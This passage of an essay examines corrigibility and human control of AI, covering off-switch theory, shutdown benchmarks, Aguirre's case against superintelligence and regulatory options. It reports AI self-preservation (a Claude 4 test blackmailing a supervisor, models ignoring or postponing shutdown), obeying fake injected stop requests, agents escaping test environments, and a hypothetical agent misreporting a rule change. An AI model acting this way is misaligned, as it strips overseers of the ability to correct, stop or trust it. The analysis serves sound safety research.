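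Sometimes the agent would be right to ignore the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer its passenger an off-button. The danger is an overconfident agent, which may be 99% sure and still be wrong half the time. People need the switch most when the agent is confidently wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes scenarios in which a programmer's error in the agent's model of what people value removes its incentive to follow shutdown commands.

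Soares and colleagues had already illustrated the problem with an agent that must maximise people's inner satisfaction but doesn't know what satisfies them. It would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist being turned off by anyone who wanted to stop it drugging people. The agent is uncertain only about how to satisfy people, while its designers' mistake was the goal itself, which it doesn't question.

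Designers can't solve this by making the agent doubt everything. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that a robot that is too sure has less reason to let people switch it off, while one that is too unsure is too inefficient to be useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that if the agent can learn what people want from some other source, it may disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. Uncertainty is a good reason for an agent to defer early on, but the reason weakens as the agent learns, so it can't be the only one.

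### Making the agent indifferent

Another approach is to make the agent indifferent to whether it shuts down. Soares and colleagues examined a version called utility indifference, based on a technique of Stuart Armstrong's. The agent pursues its normal goal until someone presses a shutdown button. It then pursues the goal of shutting down and receives a bonus equal to what it loses by stopping. If it expects 100 points from carrying on and 5 from shutting down, the bonus is 95, so it gains nothing by preventing the press or by causing it. The agent still shuts down after the press, because it receives the bonus whatever it does next and only the shutdown goal affects its choices.

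An indifferent agent won't make any effort to keep its off-switch working. Suppose it writes the software for the machines on a building site, and making them obey a shutdown command would take an extra minute. The agent leaves this out because the lost minute would lower its expected score and it would gain nothing to offset that. Obedient machines would make shutting down more valuable, but the bonus would shrink by the same amount.

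The bonus can also give the agent a reason to cause its own shutdown. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5. It could build an arm that presses its own button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the agent's expected score when the button isn't pressed would be 10. The bonus is designed to match that score, so the agent expects 10 whichever way the coin lands, and it builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might instead commit to doing damage whenever things went badly, so that people would shut it down. Soares and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet solved even this simple version of the problem.

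Thornley's approach relies on incomplete preferences. An agent might prefer neither of two options without regarding them as equally good, as a person might when choosing between careers in accounting and music. Thornley calls this a preferential gap and proposes building agents that have such gaps between runs of different lengths. Such an agent would prefer doing more work to doing less within a run of a given length, but would have no preference between a short run and a long one, so it would lack the usual reason to resist shutdown. Clark accepts that his argument does not apply to such an agent.

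According to Thorstad, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents of this kind in small grid worlds, where they collected coins and could press a button that gave them more time. The agents learned to choose at random how long to run and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in that time. Thorstad objects that such agents give up coins, a loss he calls a safety tax. An ordinary agent presses the button if the extra time would bring in more coins, while these agents press it only sometimes, however many coins they miss.

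He is right about the loss, but the designers intended most of it. They want to avoid an agent that extends its own run whenever this would be productive, and people can always give it more time themselves. I worry less about the coins the agent loses by choosing randomly than about the times it will delay its shutdown.

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building AIs whose only final goal is to shut down. If such an AI became dangerously capable, it would use its abilities to switch itself off, and the shutdown would also warn its developers. The AI might misbehave so that people shut it down, though Goldstein and Robinson argue that designers can overcome this problem.

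### Training models to put oversight first

Developers shape a language model's behaviour through training rather than by writing a utility function, and they increasingly train it with a document that describes how it should behave and why. In its published constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks them to give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight. Claude may disagree openly and decline work it finds wrong, but it must not lie, sabotage its work or try to escape in order to resist correction. Anthropic's main reason is that training is imperfect. A model could acquire bad values or false beliefs without knowing it, so people need to be able to find and fix these faults.

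Unlike the robot's deference, this priority does not depend on how unsure the model is. A model that is 99.9% confident should still let people stop it. The argument is that little is lost by deferring if the model's values are good and its overseers are reasonable, because they will seldom stop it without cause. If its values are subtly bad, deference gives people a chance to discover this. A model that resists correction is safe only if its values happen to be good, and nobody can yet verify that well enough to rely on it.

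The weakness of this approach is that no theorem guarantees that training has produced the priority. There is some evidence that training can produce it. In a well-known test, however, an AI agent handling a company's email learns that it will be replaced and has an opportunity to prevent this by doing harm. In one version that Thorstad describes, Claude 4 discovered that the supervisor who planned to shut it down was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal this unless he cancelled the shutdown.

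In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) had an open model, Qwen 3.6-27B, write its own training dilemmas from a set of principles partly adapted from Claude's constitution, then grade its own answers. Training reduced the average share of email test runs in which the model chose blackmail, leaks or lethal action from 79.1% to 3.8%. The training consisted only of single exchanges about dilemmas, so its effect carried over to work as an agent. On another test, which covers evading shutdown, deception and similar behaviour, the rate fell from 56.6% to 19.7%. That is a large improvement, but the model still failed about one scenario in five, so it does not consistently prioritise oversight.

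### How current models respond to a stop request

Several of the most capable models of 2025 kept working when they should have stopped. Thorstad reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 carried on working in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

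Much of this behaviour may have been confusion about conflicting instructions. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated it in three leading models by explaining that, to shut down, they only had to ask for the next problem. Thorstad adds that nothing harmful was at stake and that most of the thirteen models gave little cause for concern. Still, an operator in an emergency may not have time to find the right wording.

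*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) used a different kind of test on newer models, inserting a shutdown request into records of unfinished programming work and collecting 63,000 responses from seven models. A model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its authorised operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8% and 3.6% of cases on two sets of benchmark tasks, and in 1.4% of cases taken from real developers' sessions. Qwen 3.8 27B did worst, at 11.7% on one benchmark. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%.

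Some models carried on even after the signature check had confirmed the request, which accounted for 61% of the failures in the developers' sessions. In one benchmark test, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". A model's stated reason may not be its real one, but this is close to Russell's remark about the coffee, in that an agent can keep going without any hostility, just because its task is unfinished.

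The signature had a large effect. In an earlier round without it, Qwen's rate on the harder benchmark was 47.5%, and Fable 5's was 23% instead of zero. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake stop requests in files that the models read during their tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually obeyed genuine requests, stopped for 26 of 32 fakes, while Qwen stopped for none. An agent that stops for anyone is not under its operator's control either, because a stranger can halt it with a line of text, so a corrigible agent needs a reliable way to tell who is correcting it.

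These results are encouraging about the best models, but they cover only part of corrigibility. The test measures what a model does once a request arrives, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would get a perfect score. Other AI models also easily recognised the benchmark transcripts as tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, argue more generally that an aligned model may still fail to yield to a stop signal. The agents that left their test environments in 2026 likewise treated their limits as obstacles to finishing a task.

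### Why control needs both

Suppose a welfare ministry's AI claims agent accepts every correction, but the ministry's caseworkers approve four hundred files a day without reading them. The agent wrongly refuses people with a rare illness, and nobody corrects it because nobody notices. The agent is corrigible, but the ministry has no meaningful control over those refusals.

Now suppose the caseworkers are attentive and find the error within a week. They order the agent to change its rule, and it reports that it has, but keeps applying the old one. The ministry seemed to be in control only because it had not yet disagreed with the agent. An incorrigible system meets the tracking condition only until people change their minds. Officials could still answer for deploying the agent, but it would be harder to hold them responsible for decisions they had tried to stop.

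Overseers can correct only what they can see, so an agent that hides nothing makes them more competent. Clark notes that an agent can honestly lower the chance of intervention by making its work easier to check. An agent that instead wins over its overseers might also go a year without an override. An auditor could tell the two cases apart by planting errors and seeing whether the overseers still catch them.

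### Bad masters and justified refusals

Whether corrigibility does good depends on who does the correcting. A corrigible model would let a dictator's technicians retrain it to help the secret police. Even respectable overseers don't always act for the public good. Clark lists liability, competition and political pressure among the reasons they might intervene.

Accepting correction is different from obeying orders. A model can refuse to compile a list of dissidents and still allow technicians to switch it off. Its refusal protects people from an individual official who wants help with a crime, but not from a government that can retrain the model as often as it likes. A government would find it much harder to change a soldier's conscience.

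Developers might try to build a model that accepts correction only from legitimate overseers. A cryptographic signature can prove who sent a request, but not whether the sender ought to have the power to correct the model. If the model has to judge this for itself, one with bad values could resist any correction by deciding that its overseers are illegitimate. Institutions outside the model offer better protection if they control who holds the signing keys and can take them away. Where no such institutions exist, the objection that a model might accept correction from illegitimate overseers still has real force.

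Another objection is that a good agent would sometimes refuse to stop. Some of the examples given for this only show that people need to define shutdown sensibly. Soares and colleagues ask whether an agent operating heavy machinery should halt at once if this would endanger people nearby. It should make the machines safe first, but Soares and colleagues warn that an agent required to dispose of dangerous materials before stopping might do so in a way nobody intended.

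Accepting correction is hardest to justify when the AI is right and its overseers are wrong. For example, a government might order the shutdown of a system that has detected an epidemic, because the news is embarrassing. A corrigible system would object, explain what will happen and then stop, and people might die, as they might when ministers ignore good advice. The best argument for stopping is that overseers can't easily tell a system that is right from one that is equally sure but mistaken. If models may resist whenever they are convinced they should, the mistaken ones will resist too. This argument depends on people being unable to check a model's values, so it should weaken if they learn to do so.

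### Whether correction could wrong the AI

If an AI system had moral status, meaning that its interests mattered for its own sake, people might wrong it by shutting it down or rewriting its values. Thornley acknowledges that replacing agents that serve our old wishes with agents that serve our new ones raises ethical issues. Designing a being not to mind what people do to it is also uncomfortable, since we would not think slavery acceptable if the slaves had been bred to welcome it.

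Some kinds of correction may harm a model more than others. A pause that preserves the model is easy to reverse and probably does it little harm, whereas deletion is permanent. Retraining could be worse than a pause in one respect, because it changes what the model cares about. People who are unsure whether a model has moral status could therefore prefer to pause it, keep a copy of any version they retire, and record its objections. They could do all of this without giving the model a right to resist.

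Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (2026), he has also called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", because he thinks a model that learns in training that its welfare matters will be very hard to control.

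If he is right about consciousness, the objection probably disappears, but he states as fact what others consider uncertain. His warning about control deserves attention either way, because a model that valued its own survival would have a reason to avoid shutdown beyond finishing its tasks. But he conflates how people treat a model with what they train it to want. A company can keep the weights of a retired model, or forbid users to abuse it, without teaching the model to defend itself. If the evidence for moral status became strong, such measures might not be enough, and developers would have to ask whether to create beings that people need to be able to switch off.

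## Whether the requirement rules out general or superhuman AI

If people must be able to correct any AI that makes consequential decisions, and nobody could correct a superintelligence, it seems to follow that nobody should build one. The full argument has four steps.

1. People must keep meaningful control over every consequential decision made with AI.
2. They have such control only if they can understand the AI, change its goals, limit what it does, override its decisions and shut it down.
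3. An AGI or a superintelligence would make consequential decisions, and people would lack at least some of these abilities.
4. Therefore nobody should build one.

If the argument is sound, a demand first made about artillery shells also forbids the stated aim of several of the largest AI companies. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, made a detailed case for the argument in two essays published in 2025. The conclusion comes from the earlier essay, *Keep the Future Human*. The later one, *Control Inversion*, defends the second and third steps but recommends no policy.

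### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre thinks "human-level AI" is a poor definition of AGI, because people differ enormously in what they can do and AI already outperforms them at some tasks. He defines it by three properties with the same initials: autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing them well). A self-driving car is autonomous but not general, while a chatbot that only answers questions may be general and intelligent but not autonomous. He thinks the danger comes from systems that combine all three properties to a high degree, because they could replace people instead of helping them.

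He also sets a high bar for "full" AGI, which must be able to perform essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, without help. No human could do that, so such a system would be well beyond AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. He calls a system that matches experts at most tasks "expert-competitive", and reserves "superintelligence" for one that outperforms all human experts put together.

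### Five properties and three arguments

*Control Inversion* lists five properties that meaningful human control requires. Suppose an AI runs a country's electricity grid.

- Comprehensibility: engineers can understand what the AI is doing and why.
- Goal modification: the government can make it put lower emissions ahead of lower prices.
- Behavioural boundaries: it cannot cut the power to hospitals, whatever it would gain by doing so.
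- Decision override: an operator can cancel a blackout that the AI has planned for one city.
- Emergency shutdown: staff can switch the AI off and run the grid without it.

The list covers people's power over the system but not their responsibility for it, since none of the five properties requires anyone to be accountable for a blackout. It also leaves open how much of each property is enough. Forecasters understand a weather model well enough to rely on it without following every calculation, and whether a superintelligence passes the first test might depend on how much understanding people require.

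Aguirre then gives three reasons why people could not have this control over a superintelligence. First, control is adversarial, so people would be competing with something faster and more strategic than themselves, and would lose whatever limits they had initially placed on it. Second, even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would differ from people so much in speed, complexity and depth of thought that their control over it would be impossible or meaningless. Third, companies and countries are racing one another, businesses save money by delegating to AI, and AI systems may spread by themselves. These all weaken even the controls that engineers know how to build.

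The adversarial argument assumes that the AI wants something its overseers don't, which researchers on corrigibility are trying to prevent. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* questions the argument on other grounds, using evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that even a misaligned AGI would probably cooperate with people or keep out of their way. That would make human survival more likely, but it wouldn't ensure human control, because an AI that keeps out of people's way does not take their instructions either. The argument from racing describes circumstances that governments could change, as Aguirre wants them to. Only the argument from incommensurable minds, if it works, would show that people could never control a superintelligence, no matter how well-meaning it was or how careful they were.

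### The slow chief executive

*Control Inversion* illustrates that argument with an imaginary human chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the rate of her company. Her eight-hour day is 400 hours for the company, or ten working weeks. A one-hour meeting lasts more than a working week for the company, and if she goes away for two weeks, she misses nearly two years.

Suppose a competitor cuts its prices just after she goes home at six. By nine the next morning, her staff have had 750 hours to respond. If they wait for her, they lose customers, but if they act, she comes back to a strategy she never chose. In *Import AI 435*, Jack Clark (2025) describes the staff developing well-meaning ways to bypass her and gradually transferring her authority to themselves so that the company can run at its own speed. Clark, who works at Anthropic, found the analogy "quite persuasive".

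The argument is persuasive about daily management, but people also direct organisations that they can't follow day by day. A board that reviews its company every quarter, or about every 520 working hours, would have to meet about every ten hours if the company worked about fifty times faster. It could do this in shifts. The chief executive could also reserve ten major decisions a day for herself, or one for each week of work the company completed, which is not an unusual rate. Checking the work would be much harder, because the board would have ten hours to examine thirteen weeks of it and would depend on reports from the people who had done it.

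The company's speed is also a choice. Aguirre himself suggests building AI chips that cap how fast a model can run. An owner who used such a cap would give up much of what made the AI valuable, and might lose business to a competitor who didn't. So the analogy shows that control is a disadvantage under competition, but not that it is impossible.

### The fern and General Motors

Slowing the AI down would not help if people still couldn't understand it. Aguirre compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the bylaws required the company to do what the fern wanted, the fern would not be in control. He supports the comparison with the law of requisite variety, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby published in 1956. In Aguirre's rough version, a control system needs as many knobs and dials as the controlled system has degrees of freedom.

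That version is too strong, because Ashby's law concerns only the outcomes that matter to the controller. A thermostat can control a room's temperature just by turning the heating on or off, even though the air molecules in the room all move differently. Suppose a system faces 100 possible disturbances, an operator has four responses, and under any one response each disturbance leads to a different outcome. At best, she can reduce the 100 possible outcomes to 100 / 4 = 25. She would need 100 responses to guarantee a single outcome.

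This limits how finely people could steer a superintelligence. But the limit doesn't apply to a working off switch, which has the same result, a stopped machine, whatever the disturbance was. The law is therefore a much bigger problem for some of Aguirre's five properties than for others.

The comparison with ferns and General Motors also overlooks that people would design the superintelligence. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) urges extreme caution about creating agents much more intelligent than humans, just as chimpanzees should be careful about building humans. But it adds that people will be able to control many aspects of how they build and empower such agents.

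### What the ants could ask for

Good design requires knowing what to ask for. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer asks whether people could instruct a superintelligence sensibly, leaving aside whether it would obey them. It would probably have options that no human has thought of. Nobody can give an example of such an option, so Conitzer imagines humans whom ants have somehow aligned with the ants' wishes. He writes short memoirs by these humans, each aligned in a different way.

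| How the humans serve the ants | What happens |
|---|---|
| They help with tasks the ants understand | They build bridges and spear anteaters, but never study disease, and colonies die |
| They seek the satisfaction of killing anteaters | They breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the colonies |
| They study the world but may only inform the ants | They can point out food, but can't explain infection, and a fungus kills the ants |
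| They may take only actions the ants would recognise | They lead infected ants away, but may not develop an antifungal drug |
| They may do anything except alter the anthill, which is sacred | They fill other planets with laboratories to protect it, while the ants don't know what a planet is |
| They do what the ants would want if they understood everything | A council argues over whether ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light |

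The ants could not have foreseen the anteater farms, and nobody could explain the farms to them afterwards. The council's question may have no answer, because ants that understood physics would no longer be ants as we know them. Each rule that limits the humans to what the ants can understand also stops the humans from giving the help the ants most need.

Goal modification and behavioural boundaries depend on people understanding roughly what the AI could do. A government can meaningfully order an AI that runs a power grid to put emissions ahead of prices because the government has a fair idea of how a grid can be run. If people had no concepts for most of the AI's options, they could still give orders and the AI could obey every one, but the orders would determine very little of what happened.

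How serious this is depends on whether people would understand a superintelligence as poorly as ants understand people. Conitzer considers the possibility that it would be only slightly ahead of us, so that a talented person could understand any one of its subjects after a lifetime of study. He finds this implausible, partly because humans appeared so recently and partly because physicists still lack a good intuition for quantum mechanics after a century. The second reason is weak, because engineers have used quantum mechanics to build lasers and computer chips without that intuition. Alan Turing observed that a person with paper, pencil and rubber can in principle carry out any computation a machine can, which an ant cannot do. But someone who checked each line of a billion-line argument might still not know what it was about, so the gap in understanding could be very large in practice.

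Conitzer doesn't think the task is hopeless. He also suspects that many alignment researchers have a more modest AI in mind, such as one that far surpasses people in engineering but not in general understanding of the world. Their methods may work well for such systems, which could still be extremely dangerous. His argument therefore counts against superintelligence much more than against AGI.

### The containment theorem

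Another argument for impossibility comes from the theory of computation. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) supposed that people had written perfectly reliable rules against harming anyone. They proved that even then, no checker could, for every program and input, block the program if running it would harm people and otherwise let it run.

The proof relies on the halting problem. Turing showed that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop or run forever.

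1. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then, if *T* stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if and only if *T* stops.
4. By judging the new program, the checker would therefore reveal whether *T* stops. It could do this for every *T* and *I*, which Turing proved impossible. So there is no such checker.

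Alfonseca and colleagues extend the result to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence can simulate any program and that the state of the world may supply any input.

The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every possible program, but engineers only have to be right about the program they are building. For example, no general test for halting exists, but a program that counts to ten and stops clearly halts. The checker in the theorem must also let every harmless program run. The theorem doesn't rule out a more cautious checker that blocks every program it can't prove safe, though such a checker could block some harmless programs too.

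The assumption that a superintelligence can simulate any program applies almost equally well to a laptop, which can do so until it runs out of memory. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people are confident that opening a phone app won't set off a nuclear war, even though nobody can prove it. They doubt the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but accept that computability theory can't settle the question.

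Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can prove that certain restricted programs behave correctly, such as those that schedule trains. But they think no useful superintelligence could be restricted in this way, because one that helped with epidemics or poverty would take in the state of the world. This is a serious practical objection, though the theorem doesn't establish it. Proving that an AI's processors stop when they receive a valid shutdown signal also doesn't require the mathematical definition of harm or the accurate model of the world that would be needed to prove that the AI never harms anyone.

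### One decision or the whole system

The first premise of the argument covers "every consequential decision". If this means that a person must judge each decision before it takes effect, AGI may give advice but never act on it. Much simpler machines, including collision-avoidance systems in aircraft, would also fail the requirement, so it would amount to a ban on autonomous systems. If people need only control the system as a whole, an off switch might be enough, no matter how many of the system's decisions went unexamined.

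It is more sensible to require control over each kind of decision. People have it if they have knowingly delegated that kind of decision, set limits on it, can judge the results, and can take it back. Supporters of AGI can reasonably reply that an AGI could meet this requirement. A car can respond to its driver's wish to arrive safely without her steering it, and a government could likewise tell an AGI to keep the grid reliable and bills low, have independent engineers audit it, and replace it if it did badly. The AGI would have considerable power, but people need not lose theirs as a result, which Bales treats as a separate question.

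The reply works as long as people understand the mandate they have given. The more general a goal is, the more ways a superintelligence could find to pursue it, including some that nobody would recognise as serving it, as when "protect the anthill" led to laboratories on other planets. If a system can act in ways people can't imagine, no one can understand it well enough to meet the tracing condition, unless something other than its own judgement restricts what it can do.

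### Not yet controllable

Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that nobody has formally established that AGI or superintelligence can be controlled. Some writers infer that people will never control advanced AI from the fact that nobody has shown how, but Yampolskiy is more careful and argues separately that people cannot "fully" control it. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, argues that complete control is unattainable, and defines it as full predictability of the AI's actions and total adherence to safety requirements.

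Both may be right without affecting the requirement, because meaningful control doesn't have to be complete. A hospital can't predict everything its surgeons will do, and some will break a rule, but it still controls its operating theatres well enough to answer for what happens there.

Even so, the lack of a proven method is a sufficient reason not to hand over a consequential decision today, because whoever hands it over has to be able to control it at that time. That reason would no longer apply if somebody found a method. Aguirre's position is closer to this than his fern example suggests. He writes that the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact", and explains that he chose "approaches" partly because a very different kind of system might have safety properties that people could prove. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, also does not rule out superintelligence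 permanently. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready when it comes.

### Help from other machines

One way to get there might be to use AI to oversee other AI. An AI overseer can read a system's logs as fast as the system produces them, so the slow chief executive would have an inspector as fast as her staff. Some companies hope to go further and have each generation of AI help align the next, up to superintelligence.

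Aguirre objects that this plan assumes what it needs to prove. His fern wins over a six-year-old, who writes instructions for a seven-year-old, who does the same for an eight-year-old, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Each step may seem to work, but the company does what the fern wants only as far as its managers happen to care about ferns. Small losses also accumulate, so if each of ten generations had a 95% chance of passing on people's wishes intact, the chance that all ten did so would be about 60% (0.95^10).

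That calculation assumes nobody corrects anything along the way. People could test each overseer with planted faults, and stop if it missed too many. This would work for faults people can recognise once they are pointed out, such as a hidden payment or a false log entry, but not where the AI overseer's judgement was the only evidence that a plan was good. Conitzer adds that an AI below the level of superintelligence would probably understand how things look to a superintelligence no better than people do. So AI overseers can extend human control only as far as people can check them independently.

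Mathematical proof could provide such a check. *Control Inversion* concedes that a path to controlled superintelligence might exist in theory, if developers formally verified their systems, took extreme care and expanded the systems' abilities gradually. This would require an almost complete reversal of current priorities. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre asks for a guarantee, meaning a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Engineers already give such figures for aircraft. In 2025, engineers could prove only simple properties of quite short programs, but Aguirre expected AI to make much longer proofs possible. AI has since become far better at writing proofs that a computer can check.

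The hardest part now may be choosing what to prove. Engineers might verify that the software around an AI lets it reach the outside world only through approved channels and always cuts its power when an operator presses the switch. That would secure emergency shutdown and some boundaries, but it would not prove that the operator will know when to press the switch or that the AI won't talk her out of it.

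### Capable but passive

Aguirre instead proposes building AI that lacks at least one of the three properties. What he calls Tool AI may be very capable, as long as it is narrow or passive, or people can guarantee its limits. For example, a general system with little autonomy could analyse the grid and recommend changes, and engineers would decide which to make.

Many of the benefits people hope to get from AGI may be possible without it. Aguirre points out that AlphaFold, the program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for the language model GPT-4. He admits that some cures would come later without AGI, and calls this "a real cost". But he argues that humanity can wait and still enjoy the benefits, while it might never recover from a disaster. This is a good argument for humanity as a whole, but it doesn't help patients who die before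 a cure arrives.

Passive systems also have limits. The humans who could only inform the ants could not help them against the fungus. If people can't follow an AI's reasons, they may also end up approving whatever it recommends, which Aguirre describes as clicking "yes, go ahead". He also concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable passive system that nobody can easily make autonomous. A rule that permits advisers but forbids agents would therefore have to cover what users do with a model as well as how its developer sells it.

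### From AGI to superintelligence

Aguirre grants that AI at the level of human experts "could be manageable", even if it is autonomous. Societies already more or less manage many clever people with plans of their own. His main argument against building AGI is that it would not stay at that level, because competitors would push it further and it could design better versions of itself. He adds that this progression "is not a law of nature", especially if few parties have AGI and none feels pressure to race.

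*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) gives a surprising reason to hope that an AI might choose not to switch on a more powerful one. Its example is an AI that wants only to make paperclips and could use the stronger AI's help. The stronger AI might take all the resources for itself, so the first AI would face the same control problem that people face, and under the paper's assumptions it would leave the stronger AI off. But an AI that knew how to pass on its goal reliably would not have this problem, and people could still build the stronger system themselves. Even if the argument succeeded, the AI's caution would be protecting people, rather than their own control.

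The example of the slow chief executive poses a more direct problem for AGI. Her staff are ordinary people who escape her control because they work so much faster than she does. A million copies of an expert-level AI running at fifty times human speed could escape human control in the same way, even if a human expert could understand each copy's work given enough time. Limits on speed and the number of copies would address much of this problem and would be easier to enforce than a limit on intelligence, because people can count chips. The arguments against AGI therefore support placing strict conditions on it, including that developers can stop it from becoming something more capable.

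### Building and using

A superintelligence that ran on a disconnected computer and only solved test problems would make no decisions about anyone's life. The requirement would not obviously forbid building it, so the fourth step of the argument also needs the premise that people who build a superintelligence can't keep it from making consequential decisions.

In 2026, agents in supposedly isolated tests broke into other companies' systems, which supports that premise, and a superintelligence would presumably be better at finding gaps. Aguirre adds that a company that has spent a fortune on a system will be under enormous pressure to use it, and others will be tempted to steal it. He therefore thinks it is dangerous to build a system before deciding whether it is safe.

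Building a system is still different from using it. A laboratory that kept a weak system behind verified barriers, and made it more capable only after each successful test, could learn whether control was possible without assuming that it was. But the decision to build a more capable system may affect the direction of a whole society. If nobody in the laboratory understands what the next system will be able to do, the consequences of building it are not under meaningful human control.

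### Which reading gives which answer

Much of the disagreement about whether the requirement rules out AGI comes from different ideas of control.

| What control requires | Expert-level AGI | Superintelligence with an open mandate |
|---|---|---|
| A person judges every consequential decision | May advise but not act | May not act, and people may be unable to judge its advice |
| People can predict everything the system does | Ruled out, along with much existing AI | Ruled out |
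| People can stop the system and change its goals | Permitted if it is corrigible | Permitted if it is corrigible, however little anyone understands it |
| The system responds to people's reasons, and someone understands it well enough to answer for it | Permitted within tested limits on its tasks, speed and numbers | Ruled out unless people find a way to understand and direct it |

The last reading best fits the requirement's purpose because it requires that people have what they need to direct a system and answer for it. The first two rule out machines that people control well. The third would allow a superintelligence to reorganize an economy for reasons no one could understand, as long as it stopped when asked.

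Someone might reject the first premise, accept the rest of the argument, and still want to build a superintelligence. Conitzer suggests that if there are objective moral facts, people may feel more comfortable leaving matters to a superintelligence, which is more likely than they are to discover those facts. It would also have to care about them, and people might not like what it found. Aguirre also allows that humanity may one day decide to let machines run the world, provided it does so after a worldwide discussion and with a deep scientific understanding of AI.

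The right reading also allows superhuman ability where people can judge the results. A system might design a vaccine using reasoning that no biologist could follow. If it can only propose molecules, and researchers test each one on cells, then animals, then volunteers, a health agency can use the trial evidence to decide whether to approve the vaccine, and can answer for that decision. If the same system ran the health service, it would choose whom to treat and how much to spend, and no trial could show whether it had chosen well.

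## How AI would be developed under the requirement

A law that let an AI system propose vaccines but not run a health service could bind the hospital that uses the system, the engineers who decide what it may do without approval, or the company about to train it. Lawmakers could also forbid the most capable systems altogether. A government could combine these four policies, but some forbid much more than others.

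| Policy | What it forbids | What it allows | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control at deployment | Consequential uses that nobody can direct and answer for | Building and testing any system | Regulators in each field, and courts |
| Limits on autonomy | Serious actions without human approval | Very capable advisers and narrow agents | Auditors who examine what a system has permission to do |
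| Proof before development | Training a more capable system before showing that people can control it | Weaker systems, and stronger ones that pass | A licensing body with independent evaluators |
| Prohibition of superintelligence | Building one, for a time or for good | Existing AI and weaker new systems | National agencies and international inspectors |

### Control at the point of use

Under the first policy, a company may build any AI system it likes, but a hospital may not let the system choose treatments unless someone at the hospital can direct it and answer for it. The EU's AI Act mostly works this way. The policy stays close to the requirement, which is about decisions. It is also the least burdensome, because research continues and regulators who already know medicine or banking do the checking.

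But harm can begin before deployment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in a test. Companies also use new models internally before selling them, and the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning say that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, *'We can't trust them completely'*, 2026).

Britain's proposed Manchester Compact would look inside the companies too. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on it in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

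- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

Burnham's guardrails are looser than the four policies because none specifies what happens to a developer who fails to meet it, although his principle that humans must "always retain control" sounds as strict as any of the four. No one can currently guarantee the first guardrail, either. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute (2026), the government body that tests advanced models, wrote to Burnham the day before he spoke to warn him that it had "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend.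 A country would have to stop training more capable models if it treated the first guardrail as a condition, but could carry on as before if it treated it as an aim.

The institute will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and these may determine how strict the compact is. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain has put this agreement ahead of a domestic AI law. The plan therefore depends on other governments, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) names the United States and China as the two the plan needs.

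### Limits on what AI may do

Aguirre would limit the design of AI as well as its use. In "Engineering the future", a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, he ranks systems by how many of his three properties they combine. Systems with only one are easy to manage, while those with two are more useful but need much more care. Developers can also combine several limited components into one system that people can monitor, even if some of the components are opaque.

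Aguirre would enforce this partly through the courts. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would be strictly liable, so they would pay for any harm the systems caused, even if they had been careful. Developers of more limited systems would get a safe harbour. The threat of liability would steer investment towards tools, and officials would not have to approve each product. It would work less well against the worst outcomes, because a company could not pay for a catastrophe that destroyed it.

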